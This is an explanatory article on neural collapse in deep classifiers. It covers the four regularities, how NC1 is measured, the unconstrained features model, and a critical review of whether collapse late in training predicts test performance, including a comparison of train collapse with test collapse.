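# Neural collapse and generalisation: does the geometry of late training predict test performance?

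## What neural collapse is and how it is measured

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears late in the training of neural networks that classify inputs. The vectors the network computes for examples of one class converge towards a single point, and the points for the different classes settle into a symmetric arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, documented the pattern in three standard network designs on seven image datasets. They wrote that the geometry "confers important benefits, including better generalization performance". Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, disagreed. They concluded that collapse is "primarily an *optimization* phenomenon", meaning that it concerns how networks fit their training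 data and has no clear bearing on new data.

Generalisation here means performance on new data from the same source as the training data. Performance on a different task is called transfer, and good generalisation does not guarantee good transfer. A related collapse occurs in regression, where a network predicts numbers instead of classes, but reports on regression conflict.

### A classifier and the last part of its training

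In a deep classifier, all the layers but the last compute a function $h$, which turns an input $x$ (an image, say) into a vector $h(x)$ of $p$ numbers, called the last-layer features. The final layer is linear. It has one weight vector $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for each of the $C$ classes, and computes the score $\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c$ for class $c$. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Because the final layer can only separate classes linearly, the earlier layers have to produce features that can be separated this way.

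Training adjusts the parameters of both parts to lower the training loss, a smooth measure of how far the scores are from the right answer. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which converts the scores to probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Training error is a cruder measure, the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. The loss can keep falling after the training error reaches zero. For example, a two-class network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every training example has zero training error and a loss of 0.51. If that probability rises to 0.99, the error is still zero, but the loss drops to 0.01.

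Test error is the share of mistakes a network makes on new examples from the same source as its training data. It must be measured separately from training error because modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough adjustable parameters to fit the training labels perfectly, even if those labels are random. A network that has memorised random labels has zero training error but does no better than chance on new examples.

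The terminal phase of training begins when the training error reaches zero and continues while the loss keeps falling. Papyan and colleagues set its start at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset), because mislabelled images in several of the datasets can keep a network from reaching 100%. They trained for 350 passes through the data, or 300 for ImageNet, which left a long terminal phase to observe.

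Another ingredient matters throughout this subject. Weight decay is a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which training minimises along with the loss:

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert W\rVert^2 + \lVert\theta\rVert^2\right),$$

where $W$ stacks the final weight vectors, $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the earlier layers and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Without it, a network that already classifies everything correctly can lower its cross-entropy for ever by scaling up its scores. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, showed that collapse can lag far behind the fitting of the training data, depending on the strength of weight decay.

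How the optimiser applies the penalty also affects whether a network collapses. Coupled weight decay adds the penalty's gradient to the gradient of the loss before the optimiser computes its step, while decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights directly. The two are equivalent for plain gradient descent, but not for optimisers that rescale each gradient, such as Adam (coupled) and AdamW (decoupled). Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, did about 3,900 training runs on small image datasets and found that networks trained with Adam often collapse while networks trained with AdamW do not. Both reach (almost) zero training error, so training for long enough does not guarantee collapse.

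### The four regularities

Take a training set with the same number of examples in every class. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the features of example $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ the mean of the features in class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the mean over all classes. Two covariance matrices describe the spread of the features:

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname*{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname*{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top .$$

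The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ measures how far examples' features spread around their own class mean, and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ measures how far the class means spread around the global mean. Their sum is the total covariance $\Sigma_T$ of the features.

In NC1, or variability collapse, $\Sigma_W \to 0$ as training continues, so all training examples of a class end up with the same features.

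NC2 concerns the arrangement of the class means. Seen from the global mean, they approach equal length, and every pair approaches the same angle:

$$\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert - \lVert\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\rVert \to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1} \quad (c\neq c').$$

This figure is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. The cosine follows from the centring, because vectors measured from their own mean add up to zero. If $C$ of them have length 1 and every pair has cosine $q$, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)q$, and setting this to zero gives $q = -1/(C-1)$. Since a squared length cannot be negative, no set of $C$ equally spaced directions can have a lower cosine, so the class means are as far apart as equal spacing allows.

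For example, the means of three classes can be $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which are vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. They sum to zero, and the cosine between any two is $-\tfrac12$, as the formula requires for $C = 3$. The means of four classes form the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with cosine $-\tfrac13$. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the cosine is $-1/999$, so the means are nearly at right angles.

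NC3, self-duality, ties the final layer to this figure. Stack the centred class means as the columns of a matrix $M$. Then, up to overall scale, the weights become the means:

$$\frac{W^\top}{\lVert W\rVert_F} - \frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert_F} \to 0,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

NC4 is about decisions. The class with the highest score becomes simply the class whose mean is nearest:

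$$\arg\max_c\ \langle w_c,h\rangle+b_c \;\to\; \arg\min_c\ \lVert h-\mu_c\rVert .$$

In the three-class example, if the weight vectors equal the class means and the constants are zero, a new input with features $(0.5, 0.1)$ has scores of 0.50, −0.16 and −0.34. Its distances from the three means are 0.51, 1.26 and 1.39. Class 1 has the highest score and the smallest distance, so both rules choose it. The rules agree on every input because $\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\langle h,\mu_c\rangle + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$, and when all the means have equal length, only the middle term differs between classes.

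Papyan and colleagues proved that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly and the final layer is optimal for those features, then NC3 and NC4 follow. The proof covers a final layer that minimises squared error and the widest-margin classifier, which gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards when the features are fixed.

Real networks are less tidy. Zhao and colleagues found that NC4 holds whenever training accuracy comes close to 100%, whether or not the other three do, so it is poor evidence of collapse. They also observed what they call partial collapse. Their AdamW run with the closest match between weights and means scored 0.01 on NC1 and 0.14 on NC2, as low as any optimiser they tried, but 0.49 on NC3, against 0.10 to 0.17 for the other optimisers in the comparison. The same run failed a further test that they introduced, NC0, which requires the weight vectors of all the classes to sum to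 zero. (Centred means sum to zero, so weights proportional to them must do so too.)

This does not contradict the theorem. Adding the same vector to every $w_c$ shifts all the scores equally and changes neither the probabilities nor the decision, so a final layer can have a large common component without increasing the cross-entropy. The widest-margin classifier has no such component because it uses the smallest weights that achieve a given margin, but AdamW evidently leaves one in.

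### Putting a number on NC1

Most of the debate about test performance concerns NC1. Hui and colleagues treat it as the weakest of the four claims, and hold that the others mean little without it. No finite training run brings $\Sigma_W$ exactly to zero, and the overall scale of the features can change, so researchers report the within-class spread relative to the between-class spread.

Suppose there are two classes and a single feature. The two examples in class A have values 0.9 and 1.1, and the two in class B have values −0.9 and −1.1. The class means are 1 and −1, and the global mean is 0. Each example lies 0.1 from its class mean, so the within-class variance is 0.01. Each class mean lies 1 from the global mean, so the between-class variance is 1. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is therefore 0.01, and a smaller ratio means more collapse.

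With many feature dimensions the two variances are matrices, and there is more than one way to divide them. Papyan and colleagues used

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero and ignores the rest. The effect is to compare the two kinds of spread direction by direction, but only in directions along which the class means differ. Hui and colleagues used the plain ratio of traces, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$, which counts within-class spread in every direction. They describe it as following the earlier measurements, though the two formulas are not the same.

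Under NC2, the between-class covariance is equally large in all of its $C-1$ directions, so Papyan's metric equals $(C-1)/C$ times the ratio of traces if the ratio counts only the within-class spread in those directions. The metric does not measure within-class spread in any other direction.

Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, showed that the variance the pseudo-inverse metric ignores can be large. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on ImageNet and measured the within-class variance inside and outside the space that the class means span. The variance inside fell steadily while the variance outside kept growing, so $\Sigma_W$ itself need not go to zero in a real network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ratio of traces showed no consistent downward trend across three training recipes, while the pseudo-inverse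 metric fell in all of them.

The pseudo-inverse has its own weakness because it divides by small eigenvalues. In the ImageNet network the 999th largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_B$ was about 0.002, and a direction like that can dominate the total. The result then depends on the threshold below which the software treats an eigenvalue as zero. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the pseudo-inverse also takes a lot of computation for large models.

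Xu and Liu's own proposal, the Variability Collapse Index (VCI), uses the share of the total variance that lies between classes:

$$\mathrm{VCI} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T^{\dagger}\Sigma_B)}{\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_B)} .$$

This measure is 0 under full collapse and 1 when the class means coincide. Its formula comes from the squared error of the best possible linear layer for predicting the class labels from the features, so no invertible linear change of the features can alter it. This invariance is sensible because a linear layer placed on top can undo any such change.

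A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let two classes have means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, each with variance 1 in both coordinates and no correlation between them. Now suppose we apply the map $(a,b)\to(a+b,\,b)$, which a final layer can reverse exactly, to all the features.

| NC1 metric | Two classes on a line | Two classes in the plane | The same, after the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse trace, divided by $C$ | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 |
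| Ratio of traces | 0.01 | 2 | 3 |
| VCI | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Nothing useful has changed between the last two columns, yet two of the three metrics report less collapse.

Another variant, in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), keeps the ratio of traces but inserts a weighting matrix in both, so as not to penalise a network for variance in directions that don't affect its classifier. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) compares the variance within each of a pair of classes to the distance between their means. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) sums a similar quantity over all pairs. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) measures effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the spread is distributed. On that scale, a within-class value of 4.5 counts as strong collapse.

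### Why the numbers do not travel between papers

The table shows one set of features scoring 0.005 or 0.01 depending on the formula, and differences in constants can change the score much more. Xu and Liu leave out the division by $C$, which makes the value a thousand times larger on ImageNet. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) uses the pseudo-inverse formula with sums in place of averages, over examples for $\Sigma_W$ and over classes for $\Sigma_B$, so the result grows with the number of examples per class. By this convention, the four examples on a line above score 0.01, and ten thousand examples with exactly the same spread score 25.

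The other regularities have the same problem. For NC3, Papyan and colleagues take the squared distance between the rescaled weights and means. The review *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) multiplies the two matrices and measures how far the product is from the ideal figure. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) takes one minus the average cosine between the weights and means. For NC4, Papyan and colleagues count disagreements between the two decision rules on test images, while Kothapalli's formula counts them on the training set.

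Zhao and colleagues report that, even with the same formula, the scale of each metric varies with architecture and dataset. The smallest values they saw for NC2 and NC3 were around 0.1, while NC1 went about ten times lower. Because there is no agreed value below which a network has collapsed, they compare each run with the metric's value at the start of training and with the lowest value across all their experiments. A large drop from the starting value is not enough on its own. In one comparison, NC1 fell by 99.3% under ordinary stochastic gradient descent and by 97.2% under AdamW, and they count only the first as collapse.

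Rupa sets cut-offs for the ratio of traces, 0.01 for some networks and 0.05 for others whose ratio never gets that low. With cross-entropy alone, NC1 in Rupa's setup stayed above 0.076 for 600 passes through the data, although training accuracy had been 100% since the tenth. Rupa had to switch to a squared-error loss to bring NC1 down. Randomly altering the training images, a routine way to enlarge a dataset, widens the within-class spread, so Rupa left this out on CIFAR-10, as Papyan and colleagues did on all their datasets.

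NC1 values can therefore be compared mostly between runs within one paper, where the formula, data and architecture are the same. They also depend on which examples are used. Train collapse is NC1 on the training examples, and test collapse is NC1 on new examples from the same distribution. A low NC1 on the training examples does not guarantee a low NC1 on new ones.

### The unconstrained features model

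Most of the theory of neural collapse uses a drastic simplification, which Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, introduced under the name of the unconstrained features model (UFM). The idea is that a sufficiently overparameterised network can give its training examples almost any features, so one may as well drop the network and optimise the features directly. The variables are a matrix $H$ with one freely adjustable column per training example, the final weights $W$ and the constants $b$. For squared error the problem is to minimise

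$$\tfrac12\,\lVert WH + b\mathbf{1}^\top - Y\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and the columns of $Y$ encode the correct labels. Mixon and colleagues proved that collapsed configurations are among the global minimisers, and in a simulation with three classes of three examples each, gradient descent from a small random start approached one.

Without a penalty on the features, some minimisers have not collapsed, because adding within-class spread in the null space of $W$ leaves the loss unchanged. NC1 follows if we add a penalty on the squared size of the features, a stand-in for weight decay in the missing layers. Replacing every feature vector by its class mean cannot raise the loss, which is convex in the features, and it strictly lowers the penalty unless the vectors within each class were already identical. Any minimiser must therefore have collapsed classes. Other work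 proved that simplex ETFs are global solutions under cross-entropy, and *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) added that the regularised loss has a benign landscape, in which any method that can escape saddle points will find a global minimum.

This model explains well why collapse happens on the training set, but it cannot explain test error because it assigns features only to the training examples. Mixon and colleagues write that it has "no hope of generalizing to a test set".

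### What "collapse predicts test performance" can mean

People on both sides of the debate often argue about different claims, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for another.

The weakest claim is that collapse and test performance improve together within a single training run. The original evidence is of this kind, since test accuracy mostly keeps rising after training error reaches zero. But many things change steadily during the terminal phase, and any of them would correlate with test accuracy equally well. Han and colleagues wanted a case in which collapse and test accuracy might change at different times, so they used grokking, where a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to do well on new data. Their clustering measure started to fall during memorisation, before test accuracy rose.

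A more useful claim is that, across many runs, finished models with more collapse have lower test error. If so, one could use collapse to choose between models. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* reports a correlation of this kind between normalised within-class variance and test accuracy. But such a correlation can have a common cause. Weight decay, for instance, affects both collapse and test error, so the two can vary together across runs without either influencing the other. The choice of metric also matters, since two metrics may rank the same models differently.

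The causal claim is that changing the amount of collapse changes the test error, and testing it requires an intervention. Zhao and colleagues held total weight decay fixed and gradually shifted it from decoupled to coupled, which turns AdamW into Adam. Collapse became steadily stronger on most measures, but validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out examples) barely changed. This is only weak evidence against a causal effect, because the dataset was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which Papyan's networks all scored above 99%, leaving hardly any room to improve. Interventions also tend to change more than one thing, so an optimiser that produces more collapse may affect test error in other ways.

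The last claim is a logical one, that collapse is necessary or sufficient for low test error, so a single counterexample is enough to refute either version. Hui and colleagues give several. Train collapse is not necessary, because a network trained for less than one pass through a huge dataset never fits its training set, and so never collapses, but can still match the test performance of networks that do. Train collapse is not sufficient either, because one can construct a network that maps every training example exactly to its class point and assigns new inputs at random. It would be sufficient for new inputs to land on the point of their correct class too, but that nearly restates good test performance. These counterexamples do not refute the claim about finished models, since a measurement can be a good guide to test error among the networks that people actually train without being necessary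 or sufficient for it.

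## The first evidence: test accuracy keeps rising after zero training error

The first evidence connecting collapse with generalisation comes from Papyan and colleagues, who trained three families of image classifier on seven datasets, giving 21 networks. The families were VGG, a plain stack of layers; ResNet, which adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it; and DenseNet, which passes each layer the outputs of many earlier ones. The datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), three sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10) and ImageNet.

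The team selected the 21 networks from 480 that it trained. For each pair of dataset and architecture, it tried 25 learning rates on the six smaller datasets and 10 on ImageNet. The learning rate sets how large a step the optimiser takes. For each pair, the team kept the model with the lowest test error in the last epoch (one pass through the training data). The optimiser was stochastic gradient descent with a fixed weight decay. The learning rate dropped tenfold after one third of training and again after two thirds, except on ImageNet, where it dropped after one half and three quarters.

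Several choices made it easier to fit the training data exactly. The team left out data augmentation and dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They also cut ImageNet to 600 images per class, about half the usual number, to make the classes equal in size. These choices lowered test accuracy. Their ResNet ended at 89.4% on CIFAR-10, several points below what similar networks reach with augmented images.

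The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first at the start of the terminal phase and then at the last epoch.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
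| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
| STL-10 | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairs. The median change was a gain of 0.35 percentage points and the mean was 0.50. These gains are small compared with what the networks had already learned by the time they fitted the training set. Still, the MNIST ResNet's error rate fell by more than half during the terminal phase, from 0.68% to 0.29%. DenseNet's gain of 0.05 points on CIFAR-10 amounts to only five of the 10,000 test images.

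Test accuracy fell in three networks, including two of the three trained on ImageNet. DenseNet's loss of 2.66 points on ImageNet is among the largest changes in the table. Papyan and colleagues report that within-class variation kept shrinking as training went on, and they name no exceptions, so in these three networks more collapse came with worse test accuracy.

They also write that test accuracy "continues improving steadily". With only two measurements per network, we can't distinguish a steady rise from a single jump, and the difference matters because of the learning-rate drops.

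### Resistance to adversarial examples

The second benefit they report is robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. For each of the 21 networks, the team ran DeepFool on 100 test images. This algorithm looks for the smallest change to an image that will flip the prediction. It treats the classifier as linear near the image, steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the predicted class changes. They measured robustness as the size of this change divided by the size of the image, averaged over the images.

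Between the start of the terminal phase and the last epoch, this measure rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. The change to an image needed to fool the typical network thus grew by about 2.5% of the image's size. The mean is about ten times the median, which implies that a few networks improved a lot and most improved a little. Most of the total gain in robustness came during the terminal phase.

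Papyan and colleagues had expected this from the shape of the simplex ETF. When one solves the linear system $y = Mx$ for $x$, small errors in $y$ can become large errors in $x$ if $M$ stretches some directions much more than others. The matrix of a simplex ETF stretches all its directions equally (its nonzero singular values are the same), so it resists this amplification. They cite earlier work in which networks were more robust and accurate when their layers were forced towards such matrices.

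But that earlier work constrained layers throughout the network, while neural collapse describes only the end of it. An attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers can amplify a tiny change until the features move from one class point to another, which the final layer can't undo even after neural collapse. DeepFool also finds a change that alters the predicted class, but not necessarily the smallest one, so a rising score could partly mean that the algorithm searches less well on the later network.

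### Why a simplex would resist noise

They also offer a theorem. It imagines an engineer who can place the class means anywhere, provided that none is longer than 1, and who knows that noise will disturb the features. An example of class $c$ has features

$$h = \mu_c + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

so the noise $z$ is Gaussian, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and for every class. All classes are equally common, and a linear classifier has to recover the class from $h$. The engineer wants the fewest errors when the noise is very small. The measure of success is the error exponent

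$$\beta = -\lim_{\sigma\to 0}\ \sigma^2 \log P(\text{error}).$$

Roughly speaking, the probability of an error shrinks like $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$, so a larger $\beta$ is better.

The proof starts with two classes whose means lie a distance $d$ apart. The best boundary runs halfway between them, so an error requires noise of more than $d/2$ towards the other mean. The probability of such noise shrinks like $e^{-d^2/(8\sigma^2)}$. With more classes and very little noise, the error rate depends mainly on the closest pair of means. If those two means are a distance $\Delta$ apart, no classifier can have an exponent above $\Delta^2/8$.

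It remains to push the closest pair as far apart as possible. Means shorter than 1 are a waste, because one can recentre and enlarge the whole figure until they all have length 1, and this increases every distance. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine. The largest cosine among $C$ such vectors cannot be lower than $-1/(C-1)$, by the same sum-of-vectors argument that gives the simplex ETF its angle. So $\Delta^2 \le 2C/(C-1)$, and the best possible exponent is

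$$\beta^\star = \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{2C}{C-1} = \frac{C}{4(C-1)} .$$

Only a simplex ETF reaches this bound. The matching classifier uses the class means as its weights, as in NC3, so each decision boundary lies exactly halfway between two means.

With three classes in a plane, the simplex places the means at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A lopsided alternative places them at 0, 90 and 225 degrees, so the closest two are at right angles. If $\sigma = 0.2$, the chance that noise carries an example across the midline between the closest pair is about 7 in a million for the simplex and 200 in a million for the alternative. If $\sigma = 0.5$, the chances are 4.2% and 7.9%. The simplex has the lower chance at both noise levels, but the amount of noise matters far more than the arrangement.

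The theorem's main weakness as an argument about generalisation is that it takes the noise as given and compares arrangements of the means. At best, it shows that NC2 is useful when the noise is already low. Once a network has fully collapsed, its training examples have no noise, and any arrangement that keeps the means linearly separable classifies them perfectly. Only the noise in new examples can then cause test errors, and the theorem does not show whether training reduces it.

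Papyan and colleagues try to connect neural collapse to generalisation by noting that their NC1 metric is a standard noise-to-signal ratio that statisticians use to predict misclassification. But they compute it from training features, so it predicts misclassification on the training set, where the error is already zero.

The assumption of equal noise in every direction is also doubtful. If it held, and the class means formed a simplex, a network would confuse every pair of classes equally often. Papyan and colleagues infer from the geometry's symmetry that no two classes are especially prone to confusion. But CIFAR-10 classifiers confuse cats with dogs much more often than cats with lorries, so the features of new images must deviate from their class means more in some directions than in others.

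The benefit also shrinks as the number of classes grows. If the means have length 1 and are perpendicular, the exponent is 0.25. A simplex with means of the same length has an exponent of 0.5 with two classes and 0.278 with ten, but only 0.25025 with ImageNet's thousand. With that many classes, the simplex has almost no advantage over perpendicular means under the theorem.

A more realistic model puts the noise in the inputs, so the network has to process it. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) analyses small networks on data where each class is a Gaussian cloud around its own centre. Generalisation in this setting depends mainly on how far apart the clouds are relative to their spread, even when collapse occurs.

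### Other explanations for the rise in accuracy

The learning-rate schedule is probably the most serious confounder. A high learning rate keeps the parameters moving around a good region. When the rate drops, they settle, and test accuracy often jumps within a few epochs. In a 350-epoch run the drops come at about epochs 117 and 233, so any network that entered the terminal phase before epoch 233 still had at least one drop ahead of it, and its gain in the table includes whatever that drop contributed. The drop may well speed up collapse too, in which case accuracy and collapse would improve together because they share a cause.

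The comparison is also biased upwards because the team picked the learning rate for each of the 21 networks by test error in the last epoch, which is one of the two numbers being compared. Suppose five learning rates are equally good, true accuracy doesn't change during the terminal phase, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best of the five final results will on average be 0.23 points too high. The same run's accuracy at the start of the terminal phase has no such bias, so the table would show an average gain of 0.23 points where none exists. With 25 equally good learning rates, the false gain would be 0.39 points, more than the reported median gain.

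These figures only illustrate the size of the problem. On the smaller datasets, the learning rates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.25, so most of the 25 presumably had no real chance of being selected, and the random error in a real run could be larger or smaller than 0.2. Selection can hardly explain gains of nearly three points on STL-10, but it could explain many of the gains of a few tenths, which make up most of the table. It affects the robustness results less, because nobody chose the networks for their robustness, but the learning-rate drops affect those results just as much.

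Extra training in the terminal phase could also improve test accuracy without collapse, because lowering the loss further can widen the margins between classes. Even with frozen features, whose within-class spread can't change, the final layer still moves towards the widest-margin classifier.

Separating these explanations would require a second set of networks with the same training time and learning-rate schedule, but trained in a way that prevents collapse. If their test accuracy rose by as much, collapse would not be the reason. Papyan and colleagues did not run this comparison, although later researchers have deliberately altered collapse.

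### What the 2020 data support

Papyan and colleagues describe the link between neural collapse and generalisation in three different ways. In the introduction, they write that convergence to the geometry "tends to occur simultaneously with" better generalisation, which is a claim about timing. In the conclusion, they make the stronger, causal claim that convergence "aids in the improvement of out-of-sample network performance". One sentence later, they call the direct relation between collapse and the benefits of overparameterised training a hypothesis. All three statements remain in the version published in PNAS.

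The data support the weakest claim, about timing within a single run, though with exceptions. They do not support the claim that finished models with more collapse have lower test error. Comparing the 480 models could have tested this, since each pair had at least ten finished networks that differed only in learning rate. But the paper describes the best network from each group and does not report whether the others had collapsed less.

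The comparison runs needed to support the causal claim are missing. The table is weak evidence against the logical claim of sufficiency, because three networks got worse as they collapsed further. None of them is a clear counterexample, since none had collapsed completely.

### Early doubts

Elad, Simon and Aberdam were among the first to doubt the connection with generalisation, in a 2020 PNAS commentary on the paper. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* also questioned it in 2021.

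In November 2020, Mixon and colleagues released the unconstrained features model, which added a theoretical reason for caution. Collapse appears in this model even though there are no new examples to test it on, so the appearance of collapse alone is not evidence that it helps real networks generalise.

The stronger claim nevertheless still appears in the literature. In the introduction to a review of the field, Kothapalli writes that the benefits of the collapsed geometry extend to generalisation, transfer and adversarial robustness. Of the twelve works cited for this, eleven appeared before 2020, when nobody had yet described neural collapse. Those eleven can support the general idea that tight, well-separated classes are helpful, but none was designed to test neural collapse. Kothapalli also promises to clear up misconceptions about collapse on test data.

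The discoverers were more careful by 2022. In an AIhub interview, *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), they said they had seen collapse on test data too, "but at a much slower rate", and that one of their hopes for future work was to predict a network's test performance.

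## Collapse on training data does not carry over to new data

With enough training, the features of new examples might also collapse to the class points, only more slowly than those of training examples, or they might stop tightening and stay spread out permanently. The difference matters because test error is measured on new examples. Mixon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that collapse helps a classifier generalise if its feature map generalises, which leaves open whether the feature map does.

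Most early work could not settle whether collapse carries over to new data, because its theorems and experiments dealt only with training examples. Hui and colleagues found that papers often left unclear whether "collapse" meant collapse on the training set or on new data, so they defined each separately.

### Definitions for training data and new data

Let $h_S^t$ be the feature map of a network after $t$ steps of training on a set $S$ of $n$ examples. Train collapse means that there are distinct points $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C$ such that every training example ends up at the point of its own class:

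$$\lim_{t\to\infty} h_S^t(x_i) = \mu_{y_i} \quad \text{for all } (x_i,y_i)\in S .$$

This is NC1 with the limit written out. Weak test collapse concerns a new input $x$ from the same distribution, and requires only that it ends up at one of the points:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} h_S^t(x) \in \{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C\} .$$

The point may belong to the wrong class. Strong test collapse requires the right one:

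$$\lim_{t\to\infty} h_S^t(x) = \mu_{y^*(x)}, \qquad y^*(x)=\arg\max_y\, p(y\mid x).$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the most probable label for $x$. A classifier that always outputs this label is Bayes-optimal, which means no other classifier has a lower error rate.

In all three definitions, training time goes to infinity while the number of examples, $n$, stays fixed, and the condition must hold for every $n$. Hui and colleagues keep $n$ fixed because letting it go to infinity would hide the main difficulty of learning, which is to do well with limited data. They therefore don't count the result in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* as collapse on new data, since the variance on new examples there vanishes only as the training set grows.

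Strong test collapse is infeasible under this definition. Suppose we train a network on ten random images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The chance that all ten classes appear is about 0.04%, and on average three or four are missing. Strong test collapse would still require new images from each missing class to land on a point specific to that class. We could then determine any image's most probable label from the point it landed on, so ten examples would be enough to produce the best possible classifier.

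This argument depends on the words "for every $n$". It does not establish how close a network trained on 50,000 images comes to strong test collapse, which has to be measured.

Weak test collapse is less demanding because it doesn't involve the correct labels, but it still requires the network to map a continuous range of images to a few isolated points. After any finite amount of training, a standard network computes a continuous function, so if one image changes gradually into another, its features must also move gradually from one point to the other. That transition could become ever sharper as training continues, but Hui and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to achieve weak test collapse this way.

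They do show that weak test collapse is possible. Any trained classifier can be given extra layers that convert its decision into a one-hot code, a vector with a 1 in the position of the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. If this code serves as the last-layer features, every new input maps to one of $C$ points. The decisions stay the same, and so does the accuracy. Two networks can therefore agree on every input even though only one has collapsed on new data.

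### Collapse without generalisation

Han and colleagues describe a worse case than a collapsed network that assigns new inputs at random. In theirs, the training set forms a perfect simplex and every new example goes to the point of a wrong class. Such a network has full train collapse and full weak test collapse, with an accuracy of zero. If it sends all cats to the dogs' point and all dogs to the cats' point, it even meets the wording of strong test collapse, which requires distinct points but not the ones that the training classes occupy. (Swapping the two labels would repair it.)

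Training can produce these networks, as an experiment in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* shows. The researchers replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one, so that the labels had no relation to the images. They then trained ResNet18 and a plain four-layer network, each at several widths. For the plain networks, they used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0001.

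The wide networks memorised the random labels and collapsed, while the narrower ones fitted the labels less well and collapsed less. No classifier can beat 10% accuracy on new images with equally random labels, so ordinary training produced collapse where generalisation was impossible. As intended, the experiment supports the unconstrained features model well, since a sufficiently large network evidently arranges its features the same way whatever the inputs are.

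Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, studied what happens to new examples when only some of the training labels are random. They took two classes at a time from MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and redrew between 2.5% and 40% of the training labels at random, so half of the redrawn labels were correct by chance. They trained a network with nine hidden layers of 2,048 units for 200 epochs, using ten random seeds per setting.

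They measured memorisation as the total distance between the features of the examples with redrawn labels and the mean features of new examples from the same true class. With cross-entropy, the square root of test NC1 rose roughly linearly with memorisation, as long as memorisation was not too large. They argue that a network can only fit a mislabelled image by pulling it away from similar images. This makes the network less consistent on similar new images, so the features of those images spread out.

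Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the given label to all the classes, produced the same relationship between memorisation and the spread of the test clusters. But it made the network memorise less at a given noise level, so the test clusters stayed tighter, and accuracy was higher in nearly all settings.

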